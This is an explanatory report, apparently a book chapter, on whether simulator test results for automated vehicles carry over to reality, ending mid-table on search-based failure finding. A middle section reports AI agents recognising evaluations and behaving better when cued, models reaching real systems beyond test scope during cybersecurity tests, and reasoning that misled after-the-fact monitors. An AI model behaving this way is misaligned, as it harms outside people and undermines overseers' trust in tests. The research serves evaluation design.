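Researchers seldom publish such counts. Lambertenghi and colleagues surveyed 235 studies and found that 107 compared sensor data or perception and 96 compared paths or driving behaviour. Only eight reported how often the system passed, failed or disengaged. Lambertenghi and colleagues call for shared benchmarks that give all four counts and separate routine scenarios from those near the pass limit.

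### Similar images, paths and rankings

Lambertenghi and colleagues note that similar-looking real and synthetic images can produce different responses inside a network, and that better images may leave the vehicle's behaviour unchanged. Engineers nonetheless often judge a simulator by how closely its images resemble those of a real camera.

Similar paths are stronger evidence, but a difference in stopping distance that doesn't affect the verdict in most runs can reverse it in a close run, as in the 12.5 m scenario.

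A simulator can also rank systems correctly and still produce dangerous false passes. In this invented example, three versions of the braking software face the same 1,000 hazardous crossings in simulation and in reality:

| Version | Failures in simulation | Failures in reality | False passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| B | 3 | 12 | At least 9 |
| C | 10 | 30 | At least 20 |

The versions rank in the same order in both columns, and the correlation between the columns is above 0.99. A manufacturer that used this simulator to choose between versions would correctly choose A. But if it used the same results to show that A meets the target of at most 1 failure in 1,000, it would be wrong by a factor of four.

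### From simulation to the test track

Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, carried out one of the clearest early comparisons between simulation and a full-size car. The car ran Apollo, an open-source driving system, and turned right at a junction while a pedestrian crossed the road, hesitated and walked on. The team built a virtual copy of a Californian test site and varied how long the pedestrian waited before crossing, how far they walked before hesitating, and how long they hesitated.

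The criterion had the same form as the one for the delivery vehicle: the distance between the centres of the car and the pedestrian must always exceed 2.5 m. Of 1,294 simulated tests, 2% violated it. The team took seven scenarios to the track, where a motorised platform pulled a pedestrian dummy across the road. Two of the scenarios had been unsafe in simulation, three had been safe but close to unsafe ones, and two had been clearly safe. The team ran each scenario between two and five times:

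| | Safe on the track | Unsafe on the track |
|---|---|---|
| Safe in simulation | 14 runs | 1 run |
| Unsafe in simulation | 3 runs | 5 runs |

The simulation and track verdicts agreed in 19 of 23 runs (83%). One of the 15 runs that were safe in simulation was unsafe on the track, a false pass. Five of the eight that were unsafe in simulation were also unsafe on the track, including one in which the car hit the dummy. These rates are weak evidence about the road in general, because the team picked the scenarios deliberately and several runs repeat the same one. The experiment does show that simulation can help testers choose which scenarios to run on the track, where time is expensive.

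In the false pass, the simulated car never came closer than 5.85 m to the pedestrian, but in three track runs of the same scenario the closest distances were 1.94, 6.36 and 5.73 m. A single track run would probably have confirmed the simulated pass, so one paired run for each scenario can miss a disagreement that occurs only some of the time.

Some of the differences came from the track tests themselves. A person started the pedestrian dummy by hand when a timer ran out, so it didn't always step out at the planned moment. To separate these timing errors from the simulator's errors, the team took four track runs with accurate position data and simulated each one five more times using the actual timings. The real and simulated paths still differed by 5 to 11 at the worst point, on a scale that combines metres and seconds. The car turned more sharply in simulation, possibly because the simulator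 didn't properly model a slight uphill slope. Even identical simulations of the same run differed from one another. Fremont and colleagues concluded that their simulator was good enough to find useful tests, but not to derive guarantees about the real car.

### When two simulators disagree

Checking one simulator against another is cheaper than testing on a track. *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic* (2020) tested the same pedestrian detector in two commercial simulators, PreScan and Pro-SiVIC. In each simulator, a search program looked for dangerous situations and produced 400 scenarios, which the researchers then ran in the other simulator. The detector only warns the driver, so they counted a violation when a collision or near miss occurred and the detector had not found the pedestrian.

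| Scenarios found in | Violations there | Also violations in the other simulator | No violation there | But a violation in the other simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PreScan | 229 | 78 | 171 | 38 |
| Pro-SiVIC | 236 | 212 | 164 | 0 |

Pro-SiVIC reproduced about a third of the violations found in PreScan, whereas PreScan reproduced 90% of those found in Pro-SiVIC. The two simulators' verdicts matched for 53% of the scenarios from PreScan and 94% of those from Pro-SiVIC. Both comparisons used the same simulators and detector, so the agreement rate depends on the scenarios as well as the simulators. A manufacturer could raise the rate by choosing scenarios where the simulators are likely to agree.

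The researchers had removed buildings and shadows to make the scenes match, but some differences remained. For example, the pedestrian in one simulator was a man who swung his arms, and in the other a woman who pumped hers like a sprinter. However, in 106 of the 151 PreScan violations that disappeared in Pro-SiVIC, the car and the pedestrian no longer came dangerously close, so the main cause was how they moved. The only pattern found in both simulators was that the detector failed at speeds above 72 km/h. Without physical tests, nobody could determine which simulator's other results were correct.

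In *Two is Better Than One*, Biagiola, Stocco and colleagues (2023) proposed a way to handle such disagreement. They tested three lane-keeping networks in two general-purpose simulators and predicted a failure only when both simulators agreed on it. The combination predicted failures better than either simulator alone. However, they checked the predictions against a third simulator, a virtual copy of a 1:16 scale car, so the result doesn't show that the combination predicts failures of a physical car. The rule is also unsuitable for certification. It reduces false alarms, but it counts a run as a pass if it fails in only one of the two simulators. A cautious assessor would accept a run only if it passed in both.

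### One course, four kinds of test

More recently, researchers have tried to identify which part of a simulation causes the wrong verdict. In *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025) drove a model car round indoor tracks with obstacles. They repeated the tests in software-in-the-loop simulation, in vehicle-in-the-loop tests with a real car and simulated sensor data, and in mixed reality, where software inserts virtual objects into real sensor data.

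They tested two driving systems. The first, called end-to-end, is a single network that turns camera images directly into driving commands. The second is modular: it detects obstacles with a laser-based depth sensor, plans a path and then follows it. The table shows how many runs ended with a collision or with the car leaving its lane:

| System and course | Reality | Software-in-the-loop | Vehicle-in-the-loop | Mixed reality |
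|---|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end, easy | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| End-to-end, hard | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| End-to-end, unfamiliar room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 3 of 3 |
| Modular, easy | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Modular, hard | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Modular, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 0 of 3 |

On the hard course, the end-to-end system failed every simulated run and no real ones. In the unfamiliar room, it failed every real run and no simulated ones. Making the simulator's results uniformly stricter or more lenient therefore couldn't have corrected them. On the easy course, the simulated and real verdicts always agreed, so a manufacturer that tested only there would have reported perfect agreement.

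To find the cause of the modular system's failures, the researchers bypassed its sensors and gave the planner the true positions of the obstacles. The car then completed all eight runs on the hard course, both in simulation and in reality. The failures came from perception, and the simulator's overly clean sensor data had hidden them. The simulator also made large errors in the car's motion. At the same throttle setting, for example, the simulated car travelled 30% further than the real one, but these motion errors didn't change the verdicts in this experiment.

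Failure counts can also hide differences between simulated and real results. In the vehicle-in-the-loop tests, the modular system hit a different obstacle and left its lane in a different place than on the real course, although its total of two failures looked like partial agreement. In mixed reality, it hit the obstacle at the same spot as on the real course.

Mixed reality matched the real failure count in every row, which is encouraging for manufacturers that can afford it. The small numbers, the model car and the modest quality of the simulator's images limit how far the results apply to full-size vehicles. Mixed reality also poses a problem for testing the delivery vehicle's pedestrian detector, because the inserted object is the virtual part of the image, and here that object would be the pedestrian that the network has to recognise.

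### A pass that depends on the moment

Zhan and colleagues worked with smart-home lights, which can fail without hurting anyone. Software switched a light on or off and checked the result after a set delay. All 240 trials passed in simulation. The team repeated them in a real home, where a camera watched the lights, and asked four questions about each trial:

| Question | False passes in 240 trials |
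|---|---|
| Did the system show the new state when the command came back as complete? | 240 |
| Did the system report the new state after the set delay? | 20 |
| Did the camera see the new state after the set delay? | 42 |
| Was the light in the right state once it had settled? | 0 |

The simulator's results were completely right for the last question but completely wrong for the first. All 42 failures that the camera recorded occurred when the software switched a light off, at delays of up to 0.25 s. In an earlier pilot, the camera showed the light still on in all five trials with a delay of 0.1 s.

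The rates for a light switch don't carry over to a braking system, but the distinction between whether something happens and when it happens does. A simulator that applies full braking force instantly may correctly predict that the vehicle eventually stops but mispredict its motion in the first few tenths of a second. Those tenths determine whether the vehicle stops in front of the pedestrian or beyond them. Evidence that the simulation and the real vehicle agree on "the vehicle comes to a halt" therefore can't support the claim "the vehicle brakes within 0.4 s".

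Zhan and colleagues also asked whether testers could predict false passes. They grouped their measurements by question, type of action and the chain of devices involved. For each group, they estimated the risk of a false pass as (k + ½) / (n + 1), where n is the number of simulated passes and k is the number of those that failed in reality. If 3 of 10 simulated passes failed in reality, the estimated risk is 3.5 / 11, or 32%. They then applied the estimates unchanged to a new chain, in which opening a door switched on a lamp.

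False passes in this home followed a pattern that testers could learn. In all eleven sessions (132 trials in total), the predictions were better than those of a simpler method that ignored the type of action. But when the team controlled the lighting, a table of the delays measured for each device did better still in seven of eight sessions.

Adding a second simulator didn't help, because the two agreed on every trial where both could give a verdict, and both missed the same failures. The second simulator couldn't represent delays as short as 0.05 s, so it gave no verdict on some questions involving them. Requiring a trial to pass in both simulators reduced the risk slightly, but only because it left a quarter of the trials undecided. Disagreement between simulators is a useful warning that at least one is wrong, but they may agree only because their developers left out the same things.

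### Which failures carry over

Failures that depend mainly on speed, distance and the order of events transferred fairly well. The pedestrian detector failed at high speed in both commercial simulators. In Fremont and colleagues' track tests, simulation correctly predicted five unsafe runs. The planner caused three of them by alternating between yielding to the pedestrian and driving on. But the planner also appears to have caused the one run that was safe in simulation but unsafe on the track.

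Simulation poorly predicted failures that depend on what the sensors record. The simulated model car failed on images that were less realistic than those its network had learned from, and it passed in cases where the real room or the real depth sensor caused problems. Brief failures were also easy to miss, as happened with the lights. Both problems are a concern for the delivery vehicle because its function depends on a camera image and on timing of a few tenths of a second.

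The evidence is thin, coming from one junction, two indoor rooms and a few homes. Simulated and real tests can also give the same verdict for different reasons. Fremont and colleagues traced their one collision to the perception system losing the pedestrian for at least a second. The simulated run of that scenario was also unsafe, but an assessor would want to know whether it had the same cause. If it didn't, fixing the simulated fault might leave the real one in place.

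### Simulators that learn the world from data

In an ordinary simulator, engineers write the rules for how the vehicle, the camera and the pedestrian behave. A world model is a neural network that learns from recordings how scenes change, then generates the next images in response to the driving software's commands. It can serve as the whole test environment.

Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict* that using a world model as the simulator reverses the usual trust relation. Normally, engineers use a simulator they have checked to test driving software they don't yet trust. A world model is itself an unverified product of machine learning, so engineers have to validate it before they can rely on its test results. The problem is smaller for learned simulators that reconstruct a recorded street in three dimensions, because engineers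 can compare the reconstruction with the recording. They can't do this for a fully generative model, because it produces futures that nobody has recorded.

A manufacturer can test the gap between a world model and reality by staging a generated scenario on a test track and comparing the two verdicts. Oefinger and colleagues call this gap immeasurable, which is too strong, since the highest level of their own scheme requires such comparisons. Validation has to rely more on these paired runs than it does for an ordinary simulator, because engineers can't check a world model's parts one by one. It contains no separate brake model whose 7.7 m they could recompute by hand.

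A second problem is that world models learn mostly from ordinary driving, in which people seldom brake as hard as they can. A thousand hours of recordings at twenty images a second contain 72 million images. If the drivers made ten emergency stops in that time, each lasting 1.4 s, about 280 images would show one, fewer than 1 in 250,000. But the delivery vehicle brakes this way in the test. The recordings therefore support the model's predictions only where the tested software acts like the recorded drivers, a limitation Oefinger and colleagues call the action-coverage gap.

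The resulting errors could easily favour the vehicle. In almost all recordings, the pedestrian crosses unharmed. A model that has learned this pattern might move the generated pedestrian out of the way whatever the vehicle does. The test would then produce a false pass, and the images would still look completely convincing.

### Five levels of evidence

Oefinger and colleagues propose five levels that a world model must reach in order before its verdicts count as safety evidence:

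| Level | What developers must show | Example for the delivery vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| L0, generation quality | The video looks realistic and stays coherent | The parked van doesn't change shape |
| L1, action-robust | Different commands lead to correspondingly different futures | Hard braking looks different from gentle braking |
| L2, envelope-declared | Reactions are valid within stated conditions and for a stated time, and the simulator refuses inputs outside them | The model covers dry streets for 2 s and refuses snow |
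| L3, failure-attributable | Engineers can separate the simulator's errors from those of the driving software | They can tell a missed pedestrian from one who suddenly jumped sideways in the video |
| L4, verdict-transfer-validated | Good results in simulation predict good results in reality | Vehicles that pass in the generated street also pass on the track |

The lowest two levels don't support a claim that a verdict is valid. L4 comes closest to the fourth premise, but the evidence it requires is a correlation between simulated and real results. That correlation was above 0.99 for the three versions of the braking software, and there were still false passes, so an assessor should also ask for the four counts.

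The team tried out the lower levels on two openly available driving models, Vista (2024) and Epona (2025), using 400 short clips. For L0, they compared statistical features of generated and real videos. For L1, they gave each model a path to follow, such as a left curve, and had it generate a video. A separate network then estimated the vehicle's manoeuvre and path from the video. For L2, they measured only how long the average error stayed within 1.8 m, half the width of an American lane.

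| Measurement | Vista | Epona |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from real video, standard measure (lower is better) | 151.3 | 159.4 |
| Distance from real video, measure more sensitive to motion (lower is better) | 51.6 | 86.1 |
| Videos that show the commanded manoeuvre (chance is 12.5%) | 33% | 54% |
| Average distance from the commanded path | 4.56 m | 2.35 m |
| Videos that end within 3 m of the commanded position | 8% | 28% |
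| Time before the average error exceeds 1.8 m | 1.6 s | 3.2 s |

Vista produced more realistic video, but Epona followed commands better, so a developer who chose between them by image quality would have picked the worse simulator for testing. Two models are too few to show how often this happens, and they differ in too many ways to identify the cause. The comparison was also slightly uneven because the team generated Epona's videos itself but used published ones for Vista. Even so, this case shows that realistic video doesn't guarantee correct reactions.

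Both models formally reach L1, but L1 requires only that a model follow commands significantly more often than chance. Vista showed the wrong manoeuvre in two out of three videos, and both models handled starting and stopping poorly.

Vista and Epona both fall well short of what the 12.5 m scenario needs. The delivery vehicle takes about 1.8 s to stop, which is beyond Vista's limit. Epona's limit is longer, but its average error grows by about 0.53 m every second and would reach roughly a metre by the time the vehicle stops, about three times the vehicle's 0.34 m margin. On real video, the estimating network was off by an average of 0.77 m, so this method couldn't confirm such a small margin even for a perfect world model.

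The team didn't check the generated reactions against real physics or test whether the models can recognise unfamiliar inputs. L3 and L4 remain unmeasured for both. Oefinger and colleagues also leave open whether the five levels are sufficient and in the right order. Zhan and colleagues have since made the kind of comparison L4 requires, but with conventional smart-home simulators.

Developers of automated vehicles are already building world models. Wayve's GAIA-1, from 2023, learned from logged driving. More recently, Waymo announced a world model that generates data for several sensors and lets its users control the scene. For simulators of this kind, Lambertenghi and colleagues suggest checking:

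- whether the images stay correct from positions that no recording vehicle occupied;
- whether other road users react plausibly;
- whether the scene remains consistent over time;
- whether the different sensors agree with one another.

They also recommend keeping the data for these checks separate from the data used to train the simulator or the driving software. If the simulator and the software were trained on the same recordings, and those recordings contain no wheelchair users, the simulator may never generate the people the software can't detect.

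Outsiders may find such checks hard to repeat. Biagiola and colleagues note that companies guard their best simulators as a competitive advantage, and mention in-house simulators at Waymo and Wayve. An approval authority could still ask for the results of paired runs, which reveal little about how a simulator works.

### Sixty paired runs

The manufacturer of the delivery vehicle uses an ordinary simulator. It finds that its network is slow to detect half-hidden pedestrians, so it retrains the network and freezes the new version. It then plans 60 paired runs. Software randomly draws 60 different hazardous crossings from those the track equipment can reproduce. None of these crossings was used to build or calibrate the simulator.

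Each crossing takes place once in simulation and once on the track, with a dummy pedestrian and the same braking software and test oracle. If the dummy steps out slightly early or late, engineers repeat the simulation with the measured timing, as Fremont and colleagues did. That team needed 10 to 15 minutes for each track run, so 60 runs would take 10 to 15 hours, plus the time to set up the equipment. The (invented) result is:

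| | Passed on the track | Failed on the track |
|---|---|---|
| Passed in simulation | 60 | 0 |
| Failed in simulation | 0 | 0 |

Agreement is 100%, with no false passes, but this doesn't prove that the risk of false clearance is zero. Only three of the simulated runs ended with less than a metre to spare, so most of the others would have passed even if the simulator had been wrong by half a metre.

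The runs also provide no evidence that the simulator can reproduce a failure, because no failures occurred. A program that always returned "pass" would have produced the same table. To distinguish the simulator from such a program, the manufacturer could add crossings that the vehicle fails in simulation, or repeat some with the old, slower network. With a dummy on the track, a collision would cost little more than a repair.

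## AI systems that can tell they are being tested

The sixty paired runs compared a simulator with a test track, but the vehicle was being tested in both. A vehicle that braked more carefully whenever engineers were testing it would pass in both settings and might still hit someone in town. The fourth premise therefore assumes, though testers rarely say so, that the system does not change its behaviour because it recognises the test.

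### From artificial images to reasoning about reality

This assumption is fairly safe for the delivery vehicle's network. The network may react differently to simulated images, but only because the pixels differ, and paired runs can expose the difference. The worst case is probably an accident of training. If engineers train and test the network on images from the same simulator, it may learn to find pedestrians by a crisp outline that only the simulator draws, and it would then do better in tests than on the road.

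Volkswagen deliberately programmed its diesel cars to recognise a laboratory emissions test from signals such as steering wheel position, speed and air pressure, and to run the full emission controls only then. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by measuring exhaust on the road, where one car emitted up to 35 times the permitted nitrogen oxides. US authorities made the deception public in 2015. Software of this kind uses specific code with fixed triggers, so investigators can look for it, and ordinary driving doesn't set it off.

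An AI agent, a language model that carries out tasks by calling tools such as a web browser, is harder to check because it can pick up clues that its surroundings are artificial without anybody having programmed it to. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) drew on tests of unreleased models by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body. According to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was in an evaluation in 96% of the runs of one test.

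The 96% figure means testers can no longer assume that the model never considers whether it is being tested. But the model may consider this without concluding that it is being tested, and neither shows that it acted differently.

### What surrounds an agent in a test

Suppose the delivery company lets an AI agent manage software updates for its vehicles. In a virtual test, the agent would work with simulated files (vehicle logs), tools (a command that installs an update), users (a fleet manager who writes messages) and a network (the vehicles and the update server).

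In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) built an environment of this kind to test whether models working as research assistants in an AI company would sabotage safety research. A second language model, the evaluator, writes the users' messages and makes up the tools' responses. With the open-source version of the team's test software, the evaluator often invented suspiciously convenient tools or obviously fake responses, so the team copied the tools and request patterns of Claude Code, a real coding assistant.

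An agent's safeguard could count as a safety function if it prevents a specific harm. For the fleet agent, the hazardous event might be the braking software restarting while a vehicle is moving, and the safe state would be the old software still running. A filter that checks the vehicle's speed and blocks any command that would cause a restart while it is moving would be a safety function. If the filter follows a fixed rule, engineers can test it by sending it commands directly, so the result doesn't depend on whether the agent suspects a test. If the only protection is that the agent has learned to refuse such requests, the result depends entirely on how the agent behaves.

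A second model that monitors the agent is somewhere in between. It can bring about a safe state only if it can block an action in time. A monitor that reads the transcripts the next morning may be useful, but it is not a safety function in this sense.

### Tests that reached real systems

In September 2026 Anthropic assessed four incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The incidents involved four models and seven test runs. Testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe.

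In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5's written reasoning mostly described its surroundings as simulated. Anthropic at first took such statements at face value, then tested them by showing fresh copies of the model each tool response on its own. The copies judged 79% of the responses to come from real systems, while the model had clearly identified evidence as real in only about 1% of its steps during the incident.

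Anthropic also reran parts of the transcript with altered evidence. At one point in the transcript, with stronger signs that the target was real, the model wrote that it might be real in about 88% of runs, up from about 11%. Yet it continued with actions outside the test in about 45% of runs, with or without those signs. When a message stated outright that the system was on the public internet, the model never continued by the original route, but in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

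A test by AISI in July 2026 went wrong for a different reason. AISI had deliberately enabled internet access, as it usually did at the time but no longer does. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues rebuilt the test as a simulation. The model often attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people.

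Anthropic also found that its new monitors, which block actions as they happen, would reliably have caught conduct like that in these incidents. Monitors that read the model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led them to conclude that nothing real was at stake.

### Realism and isolation

The incidents suggest that a virtual environment has to be realistic enough for an agent's behavior in it to carry over to real use, and isolated so that nothing the agent does affects anyone outside. *AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026) treats these as separate conditions, called fidelity and containment. Under its rule, a claim about real use can be no stronger than the weakest evidence it depends on.

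Realism and safety rarely conflict in tests of a braking network, because simulated brakes aren't connected to anything, but they often conflict in tests of an agent. In real use, the fleet agent would look up release notes online. If testers cut the connection, the lookup fails and the agent has a clue that it is in a test. If they leave the connection open, a mistaken command may reach a real vehicle. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe the same dilemma in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. Rebuilding the outside world exactly can be infeasible, while letting an unreleased model act on live systems risks causing the harms that the test is meant to predict.

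Williams and colleagues at OpenAI tried a compromise in which another language model simulated the tools. They gave it the original conversation, a copy of the program code from the right date, a database of earlier tool responses and read-only access to network services. They then used a separate model to distinguish simulated continuations from real ones. It mistook the simulated version for the real one 11.6% of the time without the extra material and 49.5% of the time with all of it, almost the 50% expected if the two were indistinguishable. Read-only access weakens isolation somewhat, because even a request that changes nothing can carry information out.

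As simulations become more convincing, an agent can also infer less from surroundings that look real, and better engineering won't remove this problem. In one of the four incidents, an internal Anthropic model spent considerable time checking whether it was on the real internet and wrongly concluded that it was on a full replica. Isolation therefore has to work whatever the agent believes. Anthropic thinks the incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended.

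### Does recognition make a pass worthless?

*Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes a passage from the system card (the developer's published safety report) for Claude Opus 4.6. According to the passage, the testing organisation Apollo Research found no egregious misalignment in early versions of the model. But the model mentioned being tested so often that Apollo didn't expect to gain much evidence for or against misalignment without substantial further experiments.

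The full argument needs four premises:

1. The agent can tell tests from real use.
2. It behaves differently because of this.
3. It behaves better in tests.
4. Testers cannot observe it in situations that it takes for real use.

If all four premises hold without exception, a pass shows only how the agent behaves in tests. Even a partial failure of the first premise matters. Suppose an agent would misbehave in 40% of certain situations, but recognises 95 of every 100 tests and behaves perfectly in those. Testers would measure a failure rate of 0.05 × 0.4 = 2%, a twentieth of the true rate, but would still have an 87% chance (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰) of seeing at least one failure in 100 independent runs. They might miss the problem if none of the five unrecognised tests gave the agent a chance to do harm.

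When an AI system can tell it is being tested, a failure loses less of its value as evidence than a pass does. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad conduct as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. This seems right, given incidents in which models called the real world a simulation.

### Measuring recognition

Testers can count how often a model mentions unprompted that it may be in a test, or they can ask it whether it is being tested. Souly and colleagues did both. Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised the possibility unprompted in 26.5% of cases without written reasoning and 36.3% with it. For a preview of Opus 4.5, the figures were 12.7% and 17.1%.

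The evaluator could roll a conversation back after the model mentioned a test and try another approach. Counting only the last attempt would miss every mention that caused a rollback, so the team also recorded mentions in any attempt.

Williams and colleagues compared three sources of material. They had GPT-5.2 produce the responses and used separate copies of it to judge whether each conversation came from a test:

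| Material | Judged to be a test | Reasoning mentions an alignment test |
|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.38% | 0.018% |
| Replayed real conversations | 5.12% | 0.007% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.20% |

The first premise is clearly true of these conventional tests, at least when models are asked whether they are being tested. The gap between the columns shows how much the results depend on the method of measurement. *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) notes that a question such as "Does this look like a test?" is itself a sign of a test. Counting spontaneous mentions avoids this problem but misses recognition that the model doesn't write down. Apollo Research (2026) therefore argues that outside testers need access to models' internal workings.

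It also matters which clues reveal the test. Souly and colleagues ran ordinary coding tasks through their environment and asked models to tell the results from records of real use. The best model was right 62% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The models still recognised the sabotage scenarios, probably from the task rather than the surroundings. Clues in the task are less of a problem than clues in the surroundings. If a request to update a moving vehicle makes the fleet agent suspect a test, the same request will make it suspicious in real use too, and it may well behave the same way in both. Fake-looking logs exist only in the test, so the behaviour they prompt may not carry over to real use.

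### Comparing conduct

Even if a model often recognises tests, this does no harm as long as its behaviour stays the same. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, calls this property evaluation invariance and criticises Anthropic for not measuring it properly. Anthropic analysed the internal workings of Mythos 5.2 and linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of the behavioural audit transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. That supports the second premise, but cheema points out that Anthropic gave little indication of whether the choices became better or worse, or by how much.

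Testers can check whether a system behaves differently when it knows it is being tested by running the same scenario with and without a clue that it is a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a task with a tempting shortcut and added one line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The cheating rate of Claude Fable 5.2 fell from 34% to 7%, while that of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the result tentative because the experiment took a couple of days and used a single environment. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn (2025) also reported that removing awareness of the test increased covert harmful behaviour and adding awareness reduced it.

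Other results contradict the third premise. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model only that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured did. Giving it the correct objective and giving it an incorrect one shifted results substantially in opposite directions. For example, an agent that treats a test as a measure of persistence might ignore a warning that it would obey in real use.

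Recognition can therefore cause false alarms as well as false passes, and testers can't correct for it by subtracting a fixed amount. If the agent recognises both versions of a test, equal results show only that the extra clue in one version made no difference. Anthropic met this problem when it rebuilt the Mythos 5 scenario as a simulation. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and two newer models misbehaved in roughly 30%. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about what they would do in reality.

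### Replaying real use

Williams and colleagues avoided the fourth premise by replaying real conversations. They took conversations that users had held with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next response. The new model therefore sees a real request in its real context, and the table above shows that replayed conversations looked no more like tests than the originals. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations in all.

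They then compared the predicted rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour with the rates after release. Across 60 comparisons, the correlation on a logarithmic scale was 0.91. But for GPT-5.4, the method was no better overall than assuming that the rates had not changed since the previous model. In the worst case, it predicted 1.7 instances of one fault per 100,000 responses, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The team traced most of the large errors to differences between the replay system and the real one, which engineers may be able to fix.

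This is the strongest of the replies, and it shows that a pass can still have some value. Replay works best for common misbehaviour, but safety functions mostly guard against rare events. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations will probably not appear in a replay of 1 million. There may be no recording of anyone asking the fleet agent to update a moving vehicle, and an agent with a new tool has no past use of that tool to replay. Testers still have to invent scenarios for those cases, and the agent may recognise them as tests.

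### What testing standards require

ISO/IEC 42119 is a series of international documents on testing AI. Part 3 is the closest to virtual testing and covers verification and validation by formal methods, simulation and evaluation. It offers guidance and doesn't prescribe a single approach. In October 2025, after a vote on the final draft, the text went back to the committee instead of being published.

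That draft, ISO/IEC DTS 42119-3, lists several reasons why AI systems are hard to verify and validate. Their surroundings may change, they may react inconsistently to unexpected input, and updates may alter them after release. The list omits the possibility that a system recognises the test. The main clause on simulation concerns cyber-physical systems, in which software controls physical equipment, so it suits the delivery vehicle better than an agent whose surroundings are files and messages.

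The EU's rules on simulator credibility are not enough for testing agents. Their five properties, from capability to fitness for purpose, describe the simulation and the people who use it, so an environment could score well on all five even if the agent could easily tell it was a test.

EU emissions law comes closer because it bans defeat devices. These are elements of a vehicle's design that sense conditions such as speed or temperature and make the emission controls less effective in normal use. Although the definition fits Volkswagen's code well, it would fit an agent badly, because nobody designed a part of the agent to detect tests and an inspector would probably find no such part to remove.

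## Automated search for failures

The delivery vehicle's braking network doesn't reason about whether it is in a test, so its manufacturer has a simpler problem than the testers of an agent. The manufacturer must decide which crossings to simulate and how many, and the fifth premise of the safety argument depends on that decision. Simulating most of the million combinations in the crossing scenario would uncover little, so manufacturers leave much of the choice to programs. Many of these programs use the results of earlier runs to pick the next one.

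### Finding failures and counting them

*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes three tasks. Falsification means finding any scenario in which the system violates its safety requirement. Most-likely-failure analysis means searching for the failure with the highest probability in real use. Failure probability estimation means estimating how often the system would fail. An engineer repairing the network needs examples of failures, while an approval authority also needs to know the failure rate.

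Suppose a search program finds 300 collisions in 1,000 runs. Because the program steered its tests towards collisions, the 30% measures how well it searches, and the vehicle's failure rate on the road could be a thousand times lower. Testing 1,000 randomly drawn crossings without a collision gives some evidence about that rate but gives engineers nothing to repair.

*Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) proposes a single method for finding failures, identifying the most likely ones, and estimating the probability of failure. To estimate the probability, the method has to work out where the failures are, so it can do the first two tasks along the way. If it locates the failures poorly, the estimate will be inaccurate too.

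### Random draws and fixed plans

For random sampling, engineers supply a simulator, a test oracle and a distribution for each parameter. The program draws a value for every parameter, runs the scenario and stores the verdict, repeating this until it has used up its budget, and then returns a list of failures. If the draws follow the frequencies of real traffic, the share of failed runs is an unbiased estimate of the failure rate in the simulator.

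Combinatorial sampling replaces random draws with a fixed plan, such as a grid or a set of tests that covers every pair of parameter values. The share of tests that fail then depends on the plan, so it doesn't estimate how often the function would fail on the road.

Neither method learns from its results, so both are slow to find rare failures. But random sampling takes little effort and rarely gives misleading results. It is therefore the natural baseline for more sophisticated methods, though published comparisons often omit it.

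### Following the robustness value downhill

An optimiser searches for failures by minimising the oracle's robustness value, which is the margin in metres by which a run passed or failed. It takes the parameter ranges, the simulator, the oracle and a starting scenario as inputs. In each round it changes a parameter, runs the new scenario and keeps the change if the robustness falls. It returns the scenario with the lowest robustness.

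Suppose engineers vary the pedestrian's speed from 1 to 10 km/h and the warning time from 1.1 to 2 s in the delivery vehicle's crossing. The warning time is how long the vehicle, at its full 40 km/h, would take to reach the pedestrian's line from the moment the pedestrian becomes visible. The 12.5 m scenario has a warning time of 1.125 s. Unknown to the engineers, the network responds more slowly to fast pedestrians. The brakes take effect after 0.4 s for anyone moving at up to 5 km/h, and 0.05 s later for every km/h above that.

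| Run | Pedestrian's speed | Warning time | Robustness | What the program does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
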